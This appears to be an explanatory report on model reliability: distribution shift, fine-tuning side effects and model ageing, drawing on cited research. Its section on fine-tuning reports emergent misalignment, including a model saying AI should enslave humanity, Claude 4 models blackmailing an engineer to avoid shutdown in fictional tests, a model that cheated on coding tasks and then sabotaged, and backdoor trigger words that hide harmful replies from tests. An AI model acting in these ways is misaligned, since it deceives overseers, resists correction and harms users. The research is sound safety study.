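### Does a better test score mean better results elsewhere?

In many cases it does. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on data from its training distribution and on data from another. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the results often lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for:

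| New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected small photographs of the same objects (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Newly collected photographs for ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

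A simple model shows why a line might appear. Suppose a classifier computes a score for each input and is right whenever the score is positive. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, its accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that in a new setting every classifier's mean is multiplied by α and its standard deviation by γ. Then

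Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

and all the classifiers lie on one line. If α/γ is one half, a model that was right 97.7% of the time falls to 84.1%, and one that was right 84.1% of the time falls to 69.1%. Both get worse, but the better model stays ahead.

Models stop following the line if the shift affects some features more than others. If images from a new hospital differ only in the space above patients' shoulders, models that rely on that space lose far more accuracy than models that look at the lungs. In Miller and colleagues' theory, whether the line holds likewise depends on how a shift changes the pattern of variation in the data. The theory correctly identifies one of their exceptions, in which they added random noise to the pictures.

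Their most worrying exception involves models trained to find tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals. Researchers then tested the models on images from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models that were right 95% of the time on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, but training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced it considerably.

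These findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller's collection includes very weak models, some trained on 1% of the data, and across such a wide range, models with better test scores usually do better elsewhere too. D'Amour's 50 classifiers had almost identical test scores, so the scores couldn't predict which would handle pixelation best. Ordinary tests are therefore much more useful for telling a poor model from a good one than for choosing among several good models, which developers have to do more often.

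Accuracy in a new setting is only one aspect of reliability. Researchers at Stanford University compared more than 500 vision models on recognising animals, detecting cancer and classifying land use, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a summary. They measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, the ability to recognise very unfamiliar inputs, calibration, and resistance to adversarial attack. Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped with slightly different data but not clearly with calibration or with recognising unfamiliar inputs. Improving one measure usually did not harm the others, so developers could in principle combine several changes. But they would need to know which measures matter in use, and an aspect that nobody measures may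 not improve.

The exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset and then trains on the specific task. Pre-trained models scored more than 10% higher on overall reliability than models trained from scratch, mostly because they were more robust, though they were slightly less accurate on familiar data. Pre-training on images paired with text worked best.

### Does broad pre-training solve the problem or hide it?

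The older results on images are mixed. Miller and colleagues found that pre-trained models sometimes did better in new places than their ordinary scores predicted, as with the wildlife cameras, but followed the same line as other models on the satellite images. On the tissue images, pre-training didn't make the ordinary test a better guide to accuracy at the new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 models that started from one model pre-trained on a far larger collection of photographs. Accuracy on pixelated images rose to about 56%, but results still depended on the seed. On low-contrast images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

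Language models have much broader training, which might help them handle unfamiliar inputs better or might only make fewer inputs unfamiliar. Suppose a model gets 95% of familiar requests right and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If broader training raises the familiar share from 60% to 95%, its accuracy rises from 77% to about 93%, without any improvement on unfamiliar requests. Users get a more reliable model, but its weakness becomes harder to find, since a test of 100 typical requests now contains only about five unfamiliar ones.

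Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that broad training hasn't removed the problem. Spreading an instruction over several messages is a covariate shift, because it changes the wording and order of the input but not the correct answer. When Laban's team repeated its test of this on newer models in early 2026, it still found a large drop in performance. The fall in coding agents' scores when testers slightly changed familiar tasks is weaker evidence, because the agents may have memorised the original tasks or the changed ones may have been harder.

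Chen, Wu and Leskovec retrained small models on such conversations, which removed most of the loss on school maths. This fits the idea that a model does well on the kinds of input its training covered. It also shows that developers can fix a gap once they know about it.

None of these results shows how well a large language model handles material that is new to it. To find out, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included a certain kind of material, then test both on that material. Few can afford to do this at the scale of commercial models, and outsiders who test a finished model rarely know everything it was trained on.

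### Testing elsewhere, varied data and declining to answer

Testing a model at new sites shows how much its performance varies, but averaging the results can hide that variation. The old sepsis model's average AUROC across the nine hospitals is 0.65. If a tenth hospital were a random draw from the same population, a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.49 to 0.82 for its AUROC. That hospital would learn more by testing the model on its own patients, but with sepsis in 7% of stays, it would need about 1,400 stays to see 100 cases. Even then, its estimate of the share of cases the model catches would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points.

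Such a test works best before doctors see the scores. The hospitals near Boston ran the new model silently, so its alerts couldn't affect anyone's decisions. In the four-system study the alerts were live, and Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis.

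More varied training data can remove a shortcut if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer. For the COVID model, this means collecting data with the same ratio of infected to healthy patients from each source. Adding a third collection that contained only infected patients would make the data more varied but leave much of the problem in place. Even balanced data from 20 hospitals can't reveal that a cue is unreliable if it predicts the answer at all of them but not at a new hospital.

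A model can also pass unfamiliar-looking inputs to a person instead of answering. Suppose 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the model gets half of those wrong and 5% of the familiar ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 9.5%. If a detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly stops 10% of the familiar ones, the error rate among the remaining answers falls to about 6%, and people have to handle 17% of all cases. The detector can't help when the input looks normal but the right answer has changed, as when hospitals define sepsis differently. It would also miss a COVID X-ray with the expected space above the shoulders, because the image would look familiar.

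There is a mathematical limit to how robust a model's answers can be. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) considers the requirement that a model give the same answer to any two inputs within some fixed small distance of each other. Suppose any realistic image can be turned into any other through a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the last. If the model answers "ill" for the first image, it must also answer "ill" for the second, the third, and so on to the end of the chain. Only a model that gives every realistic image the same answer can meet the requirement. Hornischer's alternatives include letting the distance depend on the input and requiring the answer to stay the same only with high probability. In practice, letting the model decline to answer reduces the problem. If it says "unsure" for a wide enough band of images between "ill" and "healthy",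 a small change can turn a diagnosis into "unsure" but not into the opposite diagnosis.

Epic already recommends ignoring the new sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour when no blood count is available, because it found them too variable. In the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria during that time. They had no usable score beforehand, and the study left them out. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

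## What does training on narrow data do to behaviour on other subjects?

A company that wants a chatbot for legal research or customer service often fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Hospitals did something similar when they retrained Epic's newer sepsis model on their own records, as did Chen, Wu and Leskovec when they repaired small language models by training them on conversations. Fine-tuning usually makes the model better at the specialised work, but it can also change the model's behaviour on subjects that aren't in the new data.

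As Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

−log p(a₁ | u₁; θ + Δθ) − log p(a₂ | u₂; θ + Δθ) − …

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that earlier training set. Each u is a request in the new dataset, a is the desired answer, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The sum covers only the new dataset, so it doesn't penalise changes in the answers to other requests. Those answers can easily change because the model uses the same parameters for every subject.

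A toy model shows how far a change can spread. Suppose a model's boldness in giving advice depends on a shared number s and a separate number for each subject:

boldness on medicine = s + m

boldness on cooking = s + c

All three numbers start at 0, and the target for boldness on medicine is 1. Training moves s and m by equal steps, because each affects the result equally, and stops when both reach 0.5. This also raises boldness on cooking to 0.5, although none of the training examples are about cooking. If m counted three times as much, so that boldness on medicine were s + 3m, training would stop at s = 0.1 and m = 0.3, and boldness on cooking would rise by only 0.1. Developers would prefer the second case if they want a change to stay within medicine, and the first if they are teaching a model to be honest, since they can't write examples for every subject.

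### Training that spreads too far

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes, then asked it about unrelated subjects. Among other things, it said that AI should enslave humanity, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave against its developers' intentions on many other subjects.

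Betley's team also trained on the same code presented as material for a security course, which changed the apparent reason for writing it, and most of the broad effect disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as the defining result because the two datasets contain nearly the same text. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change.

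Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent it 330 requests that broke OpenAI's or Meta's usage rules, and GPT-4 graded the replies for harm. About 32% got the worst grade, a higher share than before the fine-tuning. Several other harmless datasets also weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo or of Meta's Llama 2. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

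Kaplan found the same effect in newer models. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests, so a drop of 19 points is about the smallest the test could reliably detect.

Training on false answers about harmless subjects can also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about school maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to nonsensical, and tested each resulting model on unrelated questions. Among the models trained on maths answers, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

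The researchers think the misalignment comes from a conflict inside the model, which writes the false answer while its internal measures still favour the true one. To test this, they trained the model on false outcomes for 12 real events, using two datasets for each. One simply asserted the false outcome. The other described a coherent world in which it had happened, and training on it moved the model's internal measures further towards the false version. The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

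The comparison is useful because both datasets contain the same false claim, but their wording also differs, so it doesn't isolate the conflict as the cause. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that ordinary updates carry the same risk, since a new true fact also contradicts what a model learned earlier. That is plausible, but they taught models only false outcomes. Screening the training data would give a company little warning of such a change in behaviour. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, compared with at least 76% of each openly harmful one.

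### How much harmful data does it take?

Many reported rates of misalignment are too low to compare with confidence. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each of two models to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from 0.9%. Kaplan therefore began by establishing how small a change their own study could detect.

Kaplan used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying only the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and compared each version with one trained only on correct answers. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

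The clearest results came from 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways. The aligned answer was to turn down resources, access or independence beyond what the task required. Another language model classified the replies. Other questions tested whether the models accepted being stopped or modified, and whether they refused harmful requests.

Kaplan first asked each version every question twice and compared the results. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of this noise came from the models' randomness and little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would.

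The harmful training then produced these falls in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same parameters gave steadily worse results from 50% upwards. (The fall at 25% is within the noise.) The gap between reasoning on and off was as large on new medical questions. After training on 75% harmful answers, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of these questions with reasoning and 42% without.

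Measurements of the models' internal activity also changed with the share of harmful content in the training data. At 75%, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. These readings also need to be compared with those from a model trained only on correct advice. That training alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content, without making the model's answers more self-interested.

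A little reasoning kept most of the change out of Qwen's answers. In a separate run at 75%, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. The aligned answers didn't seem to hide bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers directly, or that reasoning reactivates its original safety training. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to remove some of the fall. This fits the first explanation, but the result is less certain.

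Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice had a similar effect, a fall of 41 points. For Qwen with reasoning on, the fall was 6 points, and it disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position. Putting 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, without fine-tuning, didn't shift Qwen's answers.

The study covers only two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and a few kinds of behaviour. It tested most shares of harmful data with a single training run. This includes 90%, the share at which the change appeared with reasoning on, though single runs at 95% and 99% agree with that result. The questions looked like test questions, and the models might behave differently with real users. The study also discarded replies in which Qwen ran out of space before answering. When Kaplan instead cut long reasoning short and made the model answer, a fall of about 4 points remained at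 a 75% share of harmful data, even with 4,096 tokens, so the main results probably understate the change somewhat.

A company that always runs Qwen with full reasoning gets roughly the behaviour measured in the test with reasoning on. But companies often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save time and money, and that test is no evidence of how the model behaves with reasoning off. Any claim that such a model is reliable therefore needs to include the reasoning setting among its stated conditions.

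### Training that doesn't spread far enough

Bad behaviour learned from narrow training can spread to other tasks even when the training meant to correct it doesn't. Kaplan cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Further safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

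In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had worked for models used mostly for chat, but it didn't carry over to agents that read email and take actions.

Researchers tried to reduce misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on scenarios similar to the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only replies in which it declined to do so. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these replies reduced the model's misalignment rate, averaged over three fictional tests, only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with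 nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles overfitting to a test, although the model had learned to behave well in one kind of scenario rather than memorised answers. The improved score made its remaining problems harder to detect.

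A dataset in which the user, not the AI, faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice worked better. Training on it matched the best result on the fictional tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate was 19%.

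In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour carries over better than teaching with examples alone, and that doing both works best. They don't fully understand why, and they tested only Anthropic's models, mostly with Anthropic's own audits, which can miss situations nobody thought to include.

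Earlier training can also affect how a model generalises from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles they should follow, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The two models ended up with different values. The fine-tuning examples were evidently consistent with more than one general lesson, much as the X-rays in the COVID-19 collections could be classified using either the lungs or the space above the shoulders.

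These successes haven't solved the general problem. In Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Training a neural network on a new task can also make it lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning allows this because its formula has no term that rewards keeping old skills.

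The models in these studies mostly kept their general abilities. Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models still did well on harmless tasks, and slightly better than before on a few. In the study of false answers, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only modestly even when misalignment was high. A company that checks a fine-tuned model only for lost knowledge could therefore miss a large change in its behaviour.

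But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model that picks the right option can still give wrong answers when it writes its own. The models trained on false answers wrote wrong answers to new questions, yet still tended to pick the true answer from a list. The knowledge was still in the models, but users no longer got it in ordinary replies.

Fine-tuning can also damage a skill that nobody thinks to test. The original Qwen3.5-9B almost never ran out of its 8,000 tokens before answering Kaplan's questions. After training on correct medical advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of them.

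### Erosion or a new character?

One explanation for emergent misalignment, proposed by Giordani in 2025 and adopted by Kaplan, is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. This fits the finding that models refuse fewer harmful requests even after training on harmless data. But it doesn't explain why training on insecure code has little effect when the code is presented as course material. It also doesn't easily explain why training on correct medical advice weakened refusals in Kaplan's models without making them more self-interested, while training on harmful advice did both.

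The other main explanation is that the model learns a general character. It learned to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters during its original training on large amounts of text. An assistant that secretly writes insecure code resembles a malicious or deceitful character, so training on such code may make the model act more like that character on every subject. In the toy model, this corresponds to changing s rather than m.

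Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give this explanation good support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of activity shared by four unrelated kinds of narrow training. The pattern exists before any fine-tuning. Blocking it during fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without such fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

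*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both processes in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. The researchers traced the strengthened features to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those texts didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and replies based on them did. This may be because a story about a villain teaches a model what villains are like, but doesn't teach it to answer users as one.

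*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the model also becomes worse at keeping characters distinct. These accounts are compatible. Erosion is probably enough to explain the loss of refusals after harmless training, while the learned character better explains why the apparent purpose of the data matters.

Some models seem to resist this effect. Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code in 2025, and only 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Betley's team had found Qwen 2.5 models relatively unaffected by such code, but Nghiem and colleagues later made one of those models misaligned with bad medical advice, so its resistance depended on the subject of the training data. Kaplan's Qwen also appeared to resist until its reasoning was turned off. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent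 Misalignment?*, found that the effect also varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how it will answer afterwards. A low average rate of misaligned answers on a few questions is therefore weak evidence that a model resists in general.

### Does mixing in broader data help?

Adding data on other subjects usually helps, but mostly on the subjects it covers. In the toy model, if the developers add cooking examples that call for a boldness of 0, training stops at s = 1/3, m = 2/3 and c = −1/3, which gives the desired boldness on medicine and cooking. But boldness on a third subject with its own number, such as travel, still rises by 1/3, compared with 1/2 without the cooking examples.

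Qi and colleagues tried this by adding examples of refusals to the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rates are the share of replies with the worst grade for harm:

| Main training data | No refusals added | Largest number of refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 refusals) |
| 10 examples that teach total obedience | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 refusals) |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 refusals) |

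With Alpaca, mixing in 250 refusals worked about as well as mixing in 1,000. None of these mixtures made the model as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

Mixed data can also hide bad behaviour from ordinary tests. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues added three nonsense words to each harmful request in the training data, then mixed in refusals of harmful requests without those words. The resulting model's replies received the worst grade for 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but for 63.3% when the nonsense words followed the request.

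That was a deliberate attack, but something similar can happen without one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe work by Dubiński and others in which models trained on harmful data looked aligned on general questions if harmless data was mixed in or used for further training afterwards. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training examples. A developer who fine-tunes on a mixture of data should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble each part of the mixture, as well as on general questions.

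## Why does an unchanged model get worse as the world changes?

A frozen model is a fixed rule, so its error rate can change only if its inputs or the right answers change. The restaurant's straight line, for example, predicts delivery times of about 10 minutes plus 5 minutes per kilometre. If a new housing estate brings in more orders from 6 km away, the inputs have changed, but a 6 km delivery still takes about 40 minutes. This is covariate shift over time, which practitioners often call data drift. If roadworks then add six minutes to every trip, the orders look the same as before, but the right answer for each one has changed, which is called concept drift.

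People use these terms loosely. For instance, a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing. The distinction matters because developers can still train on old records after the inputs change, but not safely after concept drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* explains that in hospitals, a new laboratory instrument can shift the inputs, and a new treatment guideline can change how those inputs relate to patients' outcomes.

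Either kind of change can be sudden, like a lockdown, or gradual, like changing fashions in photographs. It can also be seasonal, so a model may get worse and then recover even though no one has changed it.

### How quickly do models age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, measured its error, and measured it again on data from some days or months later. They then computed

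relative error = later mean squared error / mean squared error at training time

so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure counts how many combinations got worse, not how much worse they got.

Some of the declines were abrupt. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. Errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waits rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. In other cases the median error hardly moved, but the gap between the smaller and larger errors widened. For example, a restaurant's wait-time predictions might be off by 2, 3 and 4 minutes in the first year and by 1, 3 and 12 minutes in the second. The median error is 3 minutes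 in both years, so a manager who tracks only the median won't notice the 12-minute miss.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to predict. They conclude that ageing is separate from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. This conclusion seems too strong, because a fixed model on a fixed distribution has the same expected error on every date. Something in the data must have changed, even if a plot of waiting times doesn't show it. Their comparison does show that the same change can make one model much less accurate and leave another almost unaffected.

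Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained models on earlier years of five datasets and tested them on later ones. With ordinary training, the scores were:

| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
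| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The last task includes a clear case of concept drift. The phrase "neural network attack" in a title once suggested a paper on computer security, but later it became more common in machine learning. Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, many designed to cope with shifts, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. Accuracy didn't always fall as the time since training grew, though. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

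Wild-Time can't show how common such losses are, because it includes only datasets with a substantial drop. Some models get worse slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models that were each trained on one year of Hong Kong hospital data, from 2008 to 2017, and tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting deaths, compared with 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data. However, AUROC only measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. If every patient's true risk fell by half, the ranking could stay the same while the model's risk estimates became twice as high as they should be.

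### Questions past the training cutoff

Language models become outdated too, because their training data stops at a cutoff date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions built from medical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 25% of the time.

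Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping sharply at the cutoff, perhaps because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. A question can therefore be risky even if its answer was published well before the cutoff. Accuracy was also lower when Guan and colleagues asked what an older guideline had recommended, at only 25% to 54% of its level on current guidelines.

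A model's cutoff may be uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the dates developers declare can be wrong by months or years. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, and so more likely to invent an answer.

Whether a test reveals any decline depends on how its questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on questions about research papers from a 26-month period. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions, but not on questions a language model had written about the same papers. A flat score on model-written questions is therefore poor evidence that a model knows about recent work.

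A language model that checks citations can mistake a genuine paper for an invented one because the paper appeared after the model's training. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested nine models on this task, and for four of them the false alarm rate was 35 to 62 percentage points higher on recent papers. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because changing the wording of the prompt alone moved the rate by 10 to 37 points. More capable models don't necessarily decline more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that newer models often declined faster on questions about the time after their release.

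### Changes that the model causes

A model can change the world it was trained on, which Freiesleben and Grote call performativity. Suppose 100 hospital patients show a certain warning sign, and 40 of them will deteriorate without treatment. A model correctly puts each patient's risk at 40% and alerts the doctors, who treat all 100, and only 10 deteriorate. Judged by outcomes, 90 of the 100 alerts look false, although 30 of them prevented harm.

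The hospital makes things worse if it retrains the model on these records. The new model learns that patients with the warning sign have a 10% risk. If the alert threshold is 20%, the alerts stop, the doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 40 in 100 deteriorate again. Recording who received treatment helps, but the hospital also needs to know what happens to similar patients who aren't treated. It can't ethically withhold treatment just to find out.

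A model's outputs can also become training data. If an airline records its refund chatbot's decisions as correct answers and trains the next version on them, that version will learn the old one's mistakes. Rare answers can disappear in the same way. Suppose a language model gives an unusual but correct answer 1% of the time, and developers train its successor on 100 of its replies. The chance that none of them contains the unusual answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, later versions trained only on each other's replies have no example to relearn it from. Adding new material from people reduces this risk.

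*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act's requirement to limit feedback loops, in Article 15(4), applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The requirement therefore fits the retrained hospital model better than the frozen one. A frozen model can also change doctors' behaviour, but only the Act's more general duties on accuracy and robustness would cover that effect.

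### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

A developer can look for changed inputs before anyone knows whether the model's answers were right:

1. Choose reference inputs from a period when the model worked well.
2. Collect recent inputs, for example from the past two weeks.
3. Measure how far apart the two groups are.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

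For a single number such as delivery distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a common measure:

D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of inputs that are no larger than x. Suppose the restaurant compares 200 old orders with 200 recent ones:

| Distance | Up to 2 km | Up to 4 km | Up to 6 km | Up to 7 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old orders | 40% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
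| Recent orders | 25% | 55% | 88% | 100% |
| Gap | 15 points | 20 points | 7 points | 0 |

If no other distance has a larger gap, D is 0.20. With n old and m recent inputs, chance alone produces a D above

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

about 5% of the time. Here the threshold is 0.136, so the restaurant should raise an alarm. With only 50 orders in each group the threshold would be 0.27, and the same gap would pass unnoticed. With 20,000 in each it would be 0.014, and a trivial change would set off the alarm. A restaurant that runs the test on new orders every week also has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes.

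In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that used 91 kinds of information to predict death within two weeks. Hospital records contain many numbers, so they compressed the records into the outputs of a model trained on the reference data, then compared those outputs using a test called maximum mean discrepancy. This ignores changes that don't affect the outputs, which should reduce the number of alarms about harmless changes.

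The test found no shift when applied to the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a rolling 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third blood test.

### Waiting for the right answers

Comparing inputs can't replace measuring errors, which requires knowing the true outcomes. The restaurant learns the true delivery time within the hour, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Using only the outcomes known so far can be badly misleading. Six months into a set of two-year loans, some have defaulted but none has been fully repaid, so every loan with a known outcome is a default. The bank can make a fairer comparison between the share of new loans that default within six months and the share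 of older loans that had defaulted by the same age.

Sometimes an organization never learns whether a model's decision was right. A bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an airline may never hear from a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal. The airline can have clerks check a random sample of decisions. If they check 200 a month and find errors in 5%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, small enough to detect a rise to 15% but not one to 6%. In the meantime, *TRIAGE* recommends watching for changes in the inputs, the predicted risks and the model's confidence, and periodically testing the model on new patients. It also recommends checking groups of patients separately, because a stable average can hide a decline in one of them.

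The restaurant example shows why an input alarm can fail to track errors. More orders from 6 km away will set off the alarm, but the line still predicts those deliveries well, so errors needn't increase. Roadworks make every prediction six minutes too short, but they don't change the distances, so the alarm doesn't go off.

Real data shows both patterns. Some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years even though the number of patients drifted downward. By contrast, *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a test of an unchanged model on 152 later patients. Neither the model's six inputs nor the rate of severe thirst differed significantly from before, and the AUROC was still 0.88. But the model now overestimated patients' risk, and its probabilities were too extreme. With so few patients, the comparison could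 have missed a modest change in the inputs, and overfitting to the original patients might also explain the poor calibration.

### When to retrain

Retraining on a schedule is easy to plan, but it can respond late to changes and wastes money if there haven't been any. With retraining every 90 days, a sudden change on a random date leaves the old model in place for 45 days on average. Retraining when an alarm signals a change can be quicker, but it depends on the alarm working and on having enough data from after the change. Either way, somebody has to collect correct answers and test the new model, which may make errors that the old one didn't.

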